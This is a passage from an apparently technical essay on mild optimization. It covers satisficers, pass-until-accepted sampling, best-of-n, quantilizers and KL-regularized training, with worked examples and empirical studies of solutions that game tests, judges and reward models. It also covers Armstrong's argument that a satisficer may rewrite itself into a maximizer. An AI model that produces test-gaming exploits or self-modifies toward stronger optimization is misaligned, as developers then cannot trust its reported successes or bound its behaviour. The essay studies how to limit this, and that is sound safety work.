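Unlike Simon's seller, who has no influence on the order of the offers, an AI system that makes its own plans chooses which to consider first. A threshold also doesn't determine which of several acceptable plans the system should pick. GreaterWrong's entry on mild optimization gives the example of a system tasked with painting one car pink. If it may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, an ordinary paint job qualifies, but so does a plan that uses enormous resources to make success 99.999999% certain.

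Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to modify itself has a reason to become a maximizer. His satisficer only needs its expected utility to reach a target. If it knows a complicated plan that would get it there, it could instead turn itself into a maximizer of the same utility and leave the planning to the maximizer, which would do at least as well. If self-modification is easy, this is the simpler way to reach the target.

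Commenters objected that a satisficer whose current plan already meets the target has no need to change. One of them, BruceyB, described a case where a satisficer does need to change. A game-show contestant wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, which raises her expected prize to 9. She can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

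The contestant could avoid rewriting herself by committing to a whole strategy in advance, but she would need the maximizer's strategy. Another proposal was to define the utility function so that 10 paperclips are worth no more than 9. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. Bounding the utility function does not make the agent mild. If a pink car is worth 1 and everything else 0, a maximizer still gains expected utility by raising its probability of getting the car from 0.999 to 0.9999.

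Armstrong's argument shows that becoming a maximizer is usually acceptable to a satisficer and is sometimes its only option. It does not show how often a satisficer would become one, because the satisficing rule alone does not determine which acceptable option it chooses.

### Sampling until something passes

A developer can settle the choice among passing solutions by drawing solutions from a language model one at a time, testing each, and submitting the first that passes. The base distribution then supplies the candidates, as the buyers do in Simon's example. This procedure doesn't favor an extreme solution over a modest one that also passes, so the extreme solution remains as rare relative to the modest one as it was in the base distribution.

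The success rate of this procedure depends on three numbers:

- p, the *solve rate*, is the probability that one draw is correct;
- τ, the *true-accept rate*, is the probability that the test accepts a correct solution;
- f, the *false-positive rate*, is the probability that the test accepts a wrong one.

A draw is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). For the procedure to succeed on draw k, the test must reject the first k − 1 draws, and draw k must be correct and accepted. This has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × a. Adding these probabilities for the first N draws gives

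success after N draws = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the formula also holds if the developer draws all N solutions at once and submits a random one of those that pass. The factor in brackets is the probability that at least one solution passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. This share does not depend on N, so more sampling can never raise the probability of success above it, and it is called the *precision ceiling*.

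In variant A, the test accepts every good solution, so τ = 1. It also accepts the exploits, which are 0.1% of all solutions and 0.11% of the wrong ones, so f ≈ 0.0011. With a solve rate of 10%, the ceiling is 0.1/0.101, or 99%. With the same test and a solve rate of only 0.1%, the ceiling is 0.001/0.00211, or about 47%. The table compares success with the *pass-at-n rate*, the probability that at least one of the N draws is correct.

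| Draws | Success, p = 10% | Pass-at-n, p = 10% | Success, p = 0.1% | Pass-at-n, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 64.9% | 65.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 100% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 100% | 41.7% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 100% | 47.4% | 100% |

With few draws, the success rate is almost the same as with a perfect test. For a test that accepts all correct solutions, Iyengar shows the gap is at most N × f, which is about one percentage point after ten draws. False positives matter only when the developer draws enough samples for them to appear.

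The good-to-exploit ratio among accepted solutions explains the drop from 99% to 47%:

good-to-exploit ratio = (τ/f) × (p/(1 − p)).

The test multiplies the odds by τ/f = 900 in both cases. At a solve rate of 10%, the model's odds are 1 to 9, and the test raises them to 100 to 1. At a solve rate of 0.1%, they are 1 to 999, and the test raises them only to 0.9 to 1. Common measures of a test's accuracy leave out the model's solve rate. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses Youden's index, τ − f, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses. The test in variant A has an index of 0.999 whichever model it checks.

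### An automatic increase in optimization

It takes 1/s draws on average to find a solution, which is about 10 at a solve rate of 10% and 474 at 0.1%. These are also the likelihood ratios of the accepted solutions. The procedure is therefore equivalent to a quantilizer with q = s, and Taylor's bound on hidden harm applies with that q. But the designer of a quantilizer chooses q, whereas a satisficer's q shrinks when a task is hard, so a developer who considers a likelihood ratio of 10 safe may get 474 without noticing.

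Mukherjee and colleagues prove that sampling until a solution passes exceeds any limit on the average likelihood ratio below 1/s. They propose staying within the limit by sometimes submitting a solution that failed the test. With a limit of 100 and a solve rate of 0.1%, their formula gives 22% good solutions, 24% exploits and 54% failed solutions, compared with 47% good solutions and 53% exploits without the limit. The limit reduces exploits and good solutions by the same factor, to less than half. With a pass-or-fail test, no limit of this kind can improve the ratio of good solutions to exploits.

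### Finding a correct solution and recognizing it

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how far repeated sampling can raise the pass-at-n rate. The models it tested are now outdated, but the pattern is still instructive. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model solved 15.9% with a single attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. On a sample of competition mathematics problems, another model's rate rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000.

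For the mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues also tested methods that pick one answer without knowing the solution, using a majority vote or a reward model. Over the same range, the largest improvement in success rate for any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Nearly every problem had a correct answer among its samples, but the methods often failed to select it.

The software results do not show this gap because the same tests were used to select solutions and to judge whether they were correct, so a wrong patch that passed raised the reported success rate. Brown and colleagues also found that the test suites for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution. A wrong solution that usually fails such a suite may pass by luck if a model produces it often enough.

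### False positives from weaker models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the gap with two sets of tests. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python tasks with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then judged those programs with the extended tests. For most models they had at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+, and they collected 50 per task on MBPP+.

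A typical false positive was a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded every number down to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Such a program is an exploit even if the model was not trying to game the tests.

The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Some models had a precision ceiling below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so they could not have matched it with any amount of sampling. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The figures may overstate the number of errors, because some tasks do not specify what a program should do with unusual inputs such as an empty list.

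Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct submission a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Submitting nothing was worth 0, and computation carried no penalty. The best number of attempts was often below 10. At a penalty of 4, it was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At high enough penalties it was zero, so the developer should not have used the model at all. At low penalties, the Code Llama and Command models could make many more attempts before the value fell, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

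There is a best number of draws because the tasks that remain after nine rejected draws are mostly hard ones, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. On any single task, the draws are independent, so the tenth is as likely to be correct as the first.

The running example shows the same effect. Suppose half of a developer's tasks have a solve rate of 10% and the other half 0.1%, with the test from variant A for both. If the developer stops after one draw per task, 2% of accepted solutions are exploits, compared with 27% if draws are unlimited. If a good solution is worth 1 and an exploit is worth −4, the best limit is 32 draws per task, which gives an average value of 0.41. With no limit, the average value is −0.34, so the developer would do better to submit nothing.

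Stroebl and colleagues describe a similar model with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones, so precision is at most 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. The best number of attempts is three if the penalty for a false positive is 0.7, two if it is 1, and one if it is 2.

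### Strong models can fool a fixed test more often

Iyengar analysed the samples that Stroebl and colleagues released and found what looks like the opposite result. The share of a model's wrong programs that passed the original HumanEval tests rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between this share and single-attempt accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP. Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs for competitive programming problems and found the same ordering among three models.

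Iyengar calls this a replication, but the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues emphasize the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports f, the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accept. Both findings can hold at once. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of tasks and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model solves 85% and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If the tests accept all correct programs, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

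A developer who switches to a stronger model therefore cannot assume that f stays the same, as it did in the calculation for variant A. The comparison between solve rates of 10% and 0.1% shows the effect of p alone. If the weaker model's wrong solutions were also less likely to pass, its ceiling would be higher than 47%.

A developer can correct the problem when the verifier gives a score instead of a pass or fail. Iyengar compared two Llama 3.1 models on 500 mathematics problems, using 19 reward models as verifiers. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given the larger model higher scores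 for right and wrong answers alike. A fixed set of tests has no threshold to adjust in this way.

### When a higher threshold helps

Raising the threshold improves the good-to-exploit ratio only if it removes a larger fraction of the exploits than of the good solutions. Suppose a stricter test for variant A rejects half the good programs and 90% of the exploits. The ratio rises from 100 to 1 to 500 to 1, and the average number of draws only doubles, to 20. If the test instead rejects 90% of the good programs and half the exploits, the ratio falls to 20 to 1.

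This can happen with real tests. Brown and colleagues checked 122 competitive programming problems and found that for 35 of them, the test suite rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. Adding such tests would remove good programs but would not remove a program like the hash table of stored test inputs described earlier, provided its author can see the new tests too. A threshold set at the highest score any solution reaches has the same weakness as best-of-n, because the outcome then depends only on which class of solutions scores highest.

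The best threshold also depends on the number of draws. With one draw, success is a = τp, so a stricter verifier can only lower it. With many draws, success approaches a/s, and removing false positives becomes worthwhile. Iyengar found this pattern for a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, another set of software issues. A language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, accepting only patches rated 0.5 or higher lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's proposed method estimates the error rates from a small labelled pilot. It used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one from four attempts onwards.

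These comparisons treat a wrong submission as no worse than no submission. If exploits do serious damage, a strict threshold can help even with a single draw, because the exploits it stops would do more harm than losing the correct solutions it rejects.

### When more judges lower precision

Developers who use language models as judges often take a majority vote among several of them. An answer that fools one judge tends to fool others, so adding judges improves the verdict less than it would if the judges made independent errors and were right more often than not.

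Iyengar describes each solution by the probability that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. Let T₁ and F₁ be the average acceptance rates of correct and wrong solutions with one judge, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates under a majority vote of k judges. The vote lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when it multiplies false acceptances by more than true ones. A majority vote turns a probability above one half into near certainty and one below it into near impossibility. It therefore favours any wrong solution that fools most judges.

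In Iyengar's example, 40% of solutions are correct. Of the wrong ones, 60% are convincing and fool a judge 75% of the time, while the rest fool a judge 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong solutions on average. A vote by a very large panel accepts 60% of them, which is all the convincing ones and none of the others. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct solutions, the panel also accepts 90%, and the precision ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if each judge instead has a 60% chance of accepting each correct solution, a large panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. More wrong solutions pass in both cases, so a higher false-positive rate alone does not show that the vote did harm.

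Repeated calls to real judges raised success on one of two benchmarks and hardly changed it on the other. On the 500 mathematics problems, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Asking nine times instead of once, with a random judge each time, raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by 2.6%. The precision ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average barely moved, and success changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates per question and by 4.8 with 64.

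Those gains don't account for the extra judge calls. When Iyengar counted each judge call the same as a new candidate in the budget, always making nine calls was 1.7 points worse than the best split of the budget on the mathematics problems and 3.8 points worse on GPQA. Always making one call was 0.1 points worse on the mathematics problems and 2.6 points worse on GPQA.

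## Best-of-n sampling: keeping the highest-scoring candidate

Best-of-n always draws n candidates and submits the one with the highest proxy reward, whereas a satisficer stops at the first solution that passes. A small n limits how strongly the method optimizes, but an n small enough to avoid exploits can be too small for the candidates to include a good solution. In variant B of the running example, the best compromise is 44 candidates, which yields a good solution 95% of the time.

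### How far best-of-n moves the base distribution

Best-of-n submits one of the n candidates it draws. A solution with base probability p appears among them np times on average, so best-of-n submits it with probability at most np. The likelihood ratio therefore never exceeds n, and Taylor's bound applies here too, so the expected hidden cost is at most n times that of the base distribution.

The exact ratio depends on a solution's rank u, the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. For a candidate at rank u to win, the other n − 1 candidates must all rank lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so if no two solutions have the same score,

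likelihood ratio = n × uⁿ⁻¹.

With n = 20, the ratio is close to 20 at the top of the ranking and about 0.00004 at the median.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹) under the new distribution. This equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, which is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that for language models this formula is an upper bound on the divergence. For example, a model that always gives the same answer has a divergence of zero for any n. In variant B, where many solutions have equal scores, the divergence of best-of-20 is 1.67 nats, while the formula gives 2.05.

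A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap of n on its likelihood ratio as best-of-n, but its divergence can reach ln n, which is nearly one nat more when n is large. The quantilizer samples only from the top 1/n of the ranking, while best-of-n takes about 63% of its winners from there. If the quantilizer is instead set to match best-of-20's divergence of 2.05 nats, it keeps the top 13% and makes no solution more than 7.7 times as probable, whereas best-of-20 can make an exploit 20 times as probable.

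### The running example

In variant B, exploits outrank everything else, so best-of-n returns one whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It returns a poor solution only if all n candidates are poor, which has probability 0.899ⁿ. In every other case it returns a good solution.

| n | Exploit | Good | Poor | Good, quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
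| 1 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 89.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 64.5% | 34.5% | 99% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 86.1% | 11.9% | 98% |
| 44 | 4.3% | 94.8% | 0.9% | 96% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 0% |

At n = 10 or 20, best-of-n does worse than the quantilizer because it sometimes draws no good solution and has to submit a poor one. At n = 1,000 it does better, since 37% of the time its candidates include no exploit.

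The best n depends surprisingly little on exploit density. The next table keeps good solutions at 10% and varies the share of exploits.

| Exploit density | Best n | Good at best n | Exploits at best n | n at which half the results are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 26.9% | 46.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 23 | 72.5% | 20.6% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 44 | 94.8% | 4.3% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 66 | 99.2% | 0.7% | 6,931 |

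Once exploits are much rarer than good solutions, each tenfold drop in their density adds only about 22 candidates to the best n, because a few dozen draws almost always include a good solution. A rough estimate of the density is therefore often enough. If the true density is 0.1%, a developer who believes it is 0.01% would draw 66 candidates and lose about one percentage point of good solutions. One who believes it is 1% would draw 23 and lose about six points. Far larger errors in n are more serious, because the number of draws at which half the selected candidates are exploits varies in proportion to the rarity of exploits.

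The best n falls as exploits become more harmful. If an exploit does as much harm as four good solutions do good, the best n falls from 44 to 29. If it does as much harm as 100 good solutions do good, the best n is 1, a single draw with no selection, which has an average value of zero.

### What happens with very many candidates

As a satisficer draws more samples, its success rate rises to the precision ceiling, which is the share of correct solutions among all those that pass. Iyengar proves that as n grows, the success rate of best-of-n instead approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the highest score.

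In variant B, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 approaches 99% success, while best-of-n approaches zero because only exploits score 1.0. If one in a hundred good programs also scored 1.0, equal numbers of good programs and exploits would have the top score, and best-of-n would approach 50%. If the exploits scored 0.8, best-of-n would approach 100% and outperform the satisficer. In variant A, all passing programs have the same score, so both methods approach 99%.

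Which limit is higher in practice depends on the scorer and the task. Iyengar compared judges' accept-or-reject verdicts with picking the answer that had the highest combined score from several weak verifiers. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the top-scored answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, while the answer selected by judges was correct about 81% of the time. On the science questions of GPQA, selection by the same kind of score was only about 43% accurate, below the 46% to 49% from a single call to a judge. For software patches on SWE-Bench Verified, taking the top-scored of two or more candidates beat every fixed threshold that Iyengar tried.

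These outcomes are hard to forecast from a small sample because they depend on the few highest scores. Iyengar's prediction for the software patches was about 5 percentage points too high when it used the observed distribution of scores. Replacing the tails of that distribution with those of a normal distribution made the prediction 7 points too low.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that if two scoring systems give the same true reward at each rank except in the top fraction δ, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. In variant B, δ is 0.1%, so the exploits can lower true reward by at most 0.02 at n = 20. A trial with 20 candidates is therefore very weak evidence about what will happen with 1,000.

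Gui and colleagues also consider independent random errors. As with trimming a quantilizer, the result depends on the tails of the error distribution. If the errors are normally distributed, more candidates always help. If the tails are heavy, true reward eventually returns to the base average. In the intermediate case, where the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, as in the Laplace distribution, true reward levels off above the base average. The decline under heavy tails can start very late. In one simulation with fairly mild heavy tails, true reward was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

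Best-of-n can do worse than random selection if the errors in the score are larger for bad solutions than for good ones. An extremely high score then most probably belongs to a bad solution, so best-of-n chooses bad solutions even though every error is normally distributed. In one simulation where this happened, the score still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

### The shape of the true-reward curve

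Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true reward can change as n increases. If average true reward is plotted against rank, their conditions concern the slope of the curve at its two ends.

| Shape | True reward as n grows | Slope at the lowest ranks | Slope at the highest ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | keeps rising | upward or flat | upward or flat |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | upward | downward |
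| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | downward | upward |
| Immediate decline | falls from the start | downward or flat | downward or flat |

The slopes do not determine the outcome in every case. In variant B, true reward rises and then falls, even though the curve is flat at both ends, with a plateau of good solutions between them.

Even when the true reward is bounded, its expected value can have both a peak and a trough as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues' claim that it has at most one peak or trough in total is too strong. Suppose one solution in a million is good and scores 1.1, above the exploits of variant B. The share of good results peaks at about 95% near n = 44, then falls to about 1% by n = 10,000 because an exploit nearly always scores highest. At n = 10 million, the share is close to 100% because the candidates almost certainly include one of the rare good solutions. The proof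 by Khalaf and colleagues applies a theorem about fixed functions to a function that changes with n.

Gui and colleagues prove a version that covers this case. The best-of-n curve has no more turning points than the curve of true reward against rank. In variant B, the reward-against-rank curve rises once and falls once, so the best-of-n curve has a single peak, and a developer can stop at the first n where one more candidate no longer helps. With the extra solutions at the top, the reward-against-rank curve rises again, so the best-of-n curve can have a second turning point.

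Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 answers per prompt to see which shapes occur with real reward models. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of the ranking was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the Python tasks of MBPP+. One of these reward models did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the start, and at 32 candidates they were 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than a random choice. The largest of these three had 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

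The peak can move even when the candidates stay the same. In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues used a fixed set of 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and changed only the reward model's input. When one model received both the question and the answer, its top-ranked 1% of answers were 5.4 points more accurate than average, and accuracy peaked at 64 candidates. When it received only the answer, its top-ranked 1% were 3.1 points less accurate than average, and accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 points lower by 256. The missing question probably doesn't fully explain the decline, because hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format did not produce a clear decline.

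### Choosing where to stop

Khalaf and colleagues find the best n by setting the derivative of expected true reward to zero. If r(u) is the average true reward at rank u, the condition is

∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. In variant B, r(u) is 1 between ranks 0.899 and 0.999 and zero elsewhere, and the condition simplifies to

0.999ⁿ × ln 0.999 = 0.899ⁿ × ln 0.899.

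The solution is n ≈ 44.2, which agrees with the peak in the table.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, applies this to measured data. The developer collects a set of solutions and obtains the proxy reward and true reward of each. The true rewards might come from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the proxy rewards to ranks, solves the equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number. It does not need the language model's probabilities, but it can only account for exploits that appear in the calibration data. In variant B, if the calibration set contained no exploits, more candidates would always appear to help.

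HedgeTune can also tune two related methods. *Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A developer can therefore draw many candidates and still optimize weakly. *Best-of-Poisson* draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, and keeps the best. Its results are almost the same as those of exponential reweighting. For equally distributed ranks and the same average proxy reward, the two methods' KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats.

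In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy reward rose within the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores served as the true reward. When the small model was misleading from the start, the best setting was to not select by its scores.

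Gui and colleagues tested how well such tuning carries over to new data. For each combination of task and reward model, they chose a cap on n using half of the data and measured its effect on the other half. For the six combinations with a bad top eighth, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was less than one point, because most did not need a cap.

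### A bound on the loss

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much true reward best-of-n can lose compared with a good policy of the analyst's choice. The bound assumes nothing about the shape of the curve. The *coverage coefficient* C is the average likelihood ratio between this policy and the base distribution, so it measures how rare the policy's solutions are there. In variant B, a policy that returns only good solutions makes each one ten times as probable as in the base distribution, so C = 10.

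The other quantity is ε², the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base distribution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and n is large enough compared with C, then up to a constant factor

loss ≤ C × ln(1/ε)/n + √(n × ε²).

The term C × ln(1/ε)/n is the loss from searching too little. It falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a candidate as good as the comparison policy's. The term √(n × ε²) is the loss from trusting the score too much, and it follows from the cap on the likelihood ratio. The average error after selection equals the average, under the base distribution, of the likelihood ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of the average squared ratio and the average squared error. The ratio averages 1 under the base distribution and never exceeds n, so its average square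 is at most n.

If a score is exact except for exploits, which it overrates by 1, then ε² equals the exploit density. In variant B, the exploits contribute 0.001 × 1² = 0.001. The good solutions, which score 0.9 instead of 1, contribute another 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, so ε² = 0.002.

Huang and colleagues prove a stronger result for cases where no solution needs a likelihood ratio far above the average. The loss from searching too little then falls exponentially, as exp(−n/C). This applies to variant B, because every good solution needs the same ratio of 10. With the constant factors set to 1, the bound on the loss is lowest at n = 32, where it is 0.29. The actual loss there is 0.06, since best-of-32 returns a good solution 93.5% of the time. The bound greatly overstates the loss in this example, but minimizing it still gives a nearly optimal n.

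The bound is loose mainly because the squared error does not distinguish rare large errors from common moderate ones. At n = 20, the term √(n × ε²) is 0.2, ten times the 2% chance of returning an exploit. But the same ε² of 0.002 could come from a score that overrates 5% of solutions from the base distribution by 0.2 each. If those solutions ranked highest, best-of-20 would return one 64% of the time and lose about 0.13 on average. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss grows with √(n × ε²), so a developer who knows only the squared error cannot count on a much smaller loss.

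The squared error also counts differences that have no effect on selection. Half of ε² in variant B comes from underrating the good solutions, which still rank far above the poor ones. If the developer divided all scores by two, ε² would rise from 0.002 to about 0.03, but best-of-n would choose the same solutions. Huang and colleagues note that this measure may make their bounds too conservative.

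In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) replace it with a pairwise error, which is how often the proxy and true reward rank two base draws differently, with half weight when only one of them scores the draws as tied. The pairwise error is 0.0011 in variant B, close to the exploit density, and rescaling the scores does not change it. They judge success by *win rate*, the probability that the selected response is better than a base draw, with ties counted as half. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. Its win rate still declines when n is too large, so they also propose a variant that penalizes large likelihood ratios and provably does not get worse as n grows.

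Win rate suits chat responses, where people usually give preferences rather than numerical grades. It is less suitable when exploits can be severe, because a program that corrupts the user's data counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly worse program.

### Separating the search from the strength of optimization

Huang and colleagues also show that no choice of n makes best-of-n optimal in general by their measure. Any method must sometimes lose an amount proportional to √(C × ε²). A thousandfold reduction in squared error reduces this unavoidable loss about 32-fold, but it reduces the worst-case loss of a perfectly tuned best-of-n only tenfold. Best-of-n falls short because drawing more candidates to find rare good solutions also increases the optimization pressure on the score.

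Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, controls the pressure with a separate parameter β. It gives each solution the likelihood ratio

(proxy reward − c)/β,

or zero if the proxy reward is below the cut-off c. The algorithm first draws n solutions and uses their scores to find the c at which the ratios average 1. It then goes through candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its ratio. It submits the first one it accepts, or one more unselected draw if it rejects all n. A larger n makes the result more accurate without increasing the intended likelihood ratios.

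Huang and colleagues recommend β = √(ε²/C), which is about 0.014 in variant B and gives a cut-off of 0.76. This makes exploits 16.9 times as probable and good solutions 9.8 times as probable, so the algorithm returns a good solution 98.3% of the time and an exploit 1.7% of the time. It examines 17 candidates on average in its selection stage. Any β between 0.014 and 0.091 gives at least 98.3% good solutions, but at β = 0.001 exploits make up 11% of the output.

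The advantage over best-of-44's 94.8% comes largely from being able to keep drawing until a candidate is acceptable. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 can also do this, and it returns good solutions 99% of the time. Pessimism is more useful when the developer does not know where to set a threshold, but the recommended β depends on the squared error and the coverage coefficient, which developers seldom know either.

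Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school math (GSM8K), competition math (MATH), and math and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and compared the algorithm with best-of-n at n = 8,192. The table shows results for one base model, Phi-3-Mini, as the percentage gain in accuracy over answers drawn without selection.

| Reward model | GSM8K: pessimism / best-of-n | MMLU: pessimism / best-of-n | MATH: pessimism / best-of-n |
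|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The setup also favoured pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suggest that the gap is small because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong. As in variant B, the comparison policy then does not need unusually large likelihood ratios, and best-of-n can come close to the optimum if the developer tunes n.

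Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this algorithm is too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, including genuinely better ones. Their method keeps best-of-n but subtracts a penalty from each candidate's score. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response. They use the prediction error as the penalty because it tends to be large for responses unlike the training data.

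On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-n with the OASST reward model peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1% at 512. Selecting on the penalty alone did almost as well, with a peak of 81.3% and a final accuracy of 80.3%, and on two harder benchmarks it beat the combination of penalty and reward score. Much of the improvement on these tasks therefore came from avoiding atypical answers, not from using the reward score better. Such a penalty can only help against exploits that look unusual, so it would not correct the common error in Wahi's example.

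## KL-regularized reinforcement learning: penalizing distance from the base model

Unlike best-of-n, which only selects among a model's outputs, KL-regularized reinforcement learning changes the model itself and penalizes it for moving away from the base distribution. Developers have widely used it to train language models on human preferences. They first fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, then train the language model on the reward model's scores. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of an exploit's rarity, so it protects poorly against rare exploits that score far above everything else.

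### The objective and its optimum

Let B(y) be the base probability of solution y, P(y) its probability after training and r(y) its proxy reward. Training maximizes

Σ P(y) r(y) − β × KL(P‖B),

where β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. Writing out the divergence turns this into

−β × Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / (B(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of the weights B(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all solutions. Dividing each weight by Z gives a probability distribution P*, and the objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(P‖P*). The first term does not depend on P, and the second is never positive, so the best policy is

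P*(y) = B(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret B as a prior belief and the exponential factor as evidence, so training approximately computes the updated belief. The λ of earlier sections is 1/β. Real training only approximately reaches the optimum, and the path it takes matters for rare exploits.

Z cancels when two solutions are compared, so

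exploit-to-good odds after training = base odds × exp(score gap/β).

In variant A of the running example, the score gap is zero, so the odds stay at 1 to 100 for every β. In variant B, the gap is 0.1. Every 2.3β of extra score makes up for a tenfold lower base probability.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Good | Exploit | Poor | Exploit, if exploits score 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 21.4% | 0.2% | 78.3% | 0.6% |
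| 0.2 | 1.80 | 89.6% | 1.5% | 8.9% | 69.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.29 | 97.2% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 2.37 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
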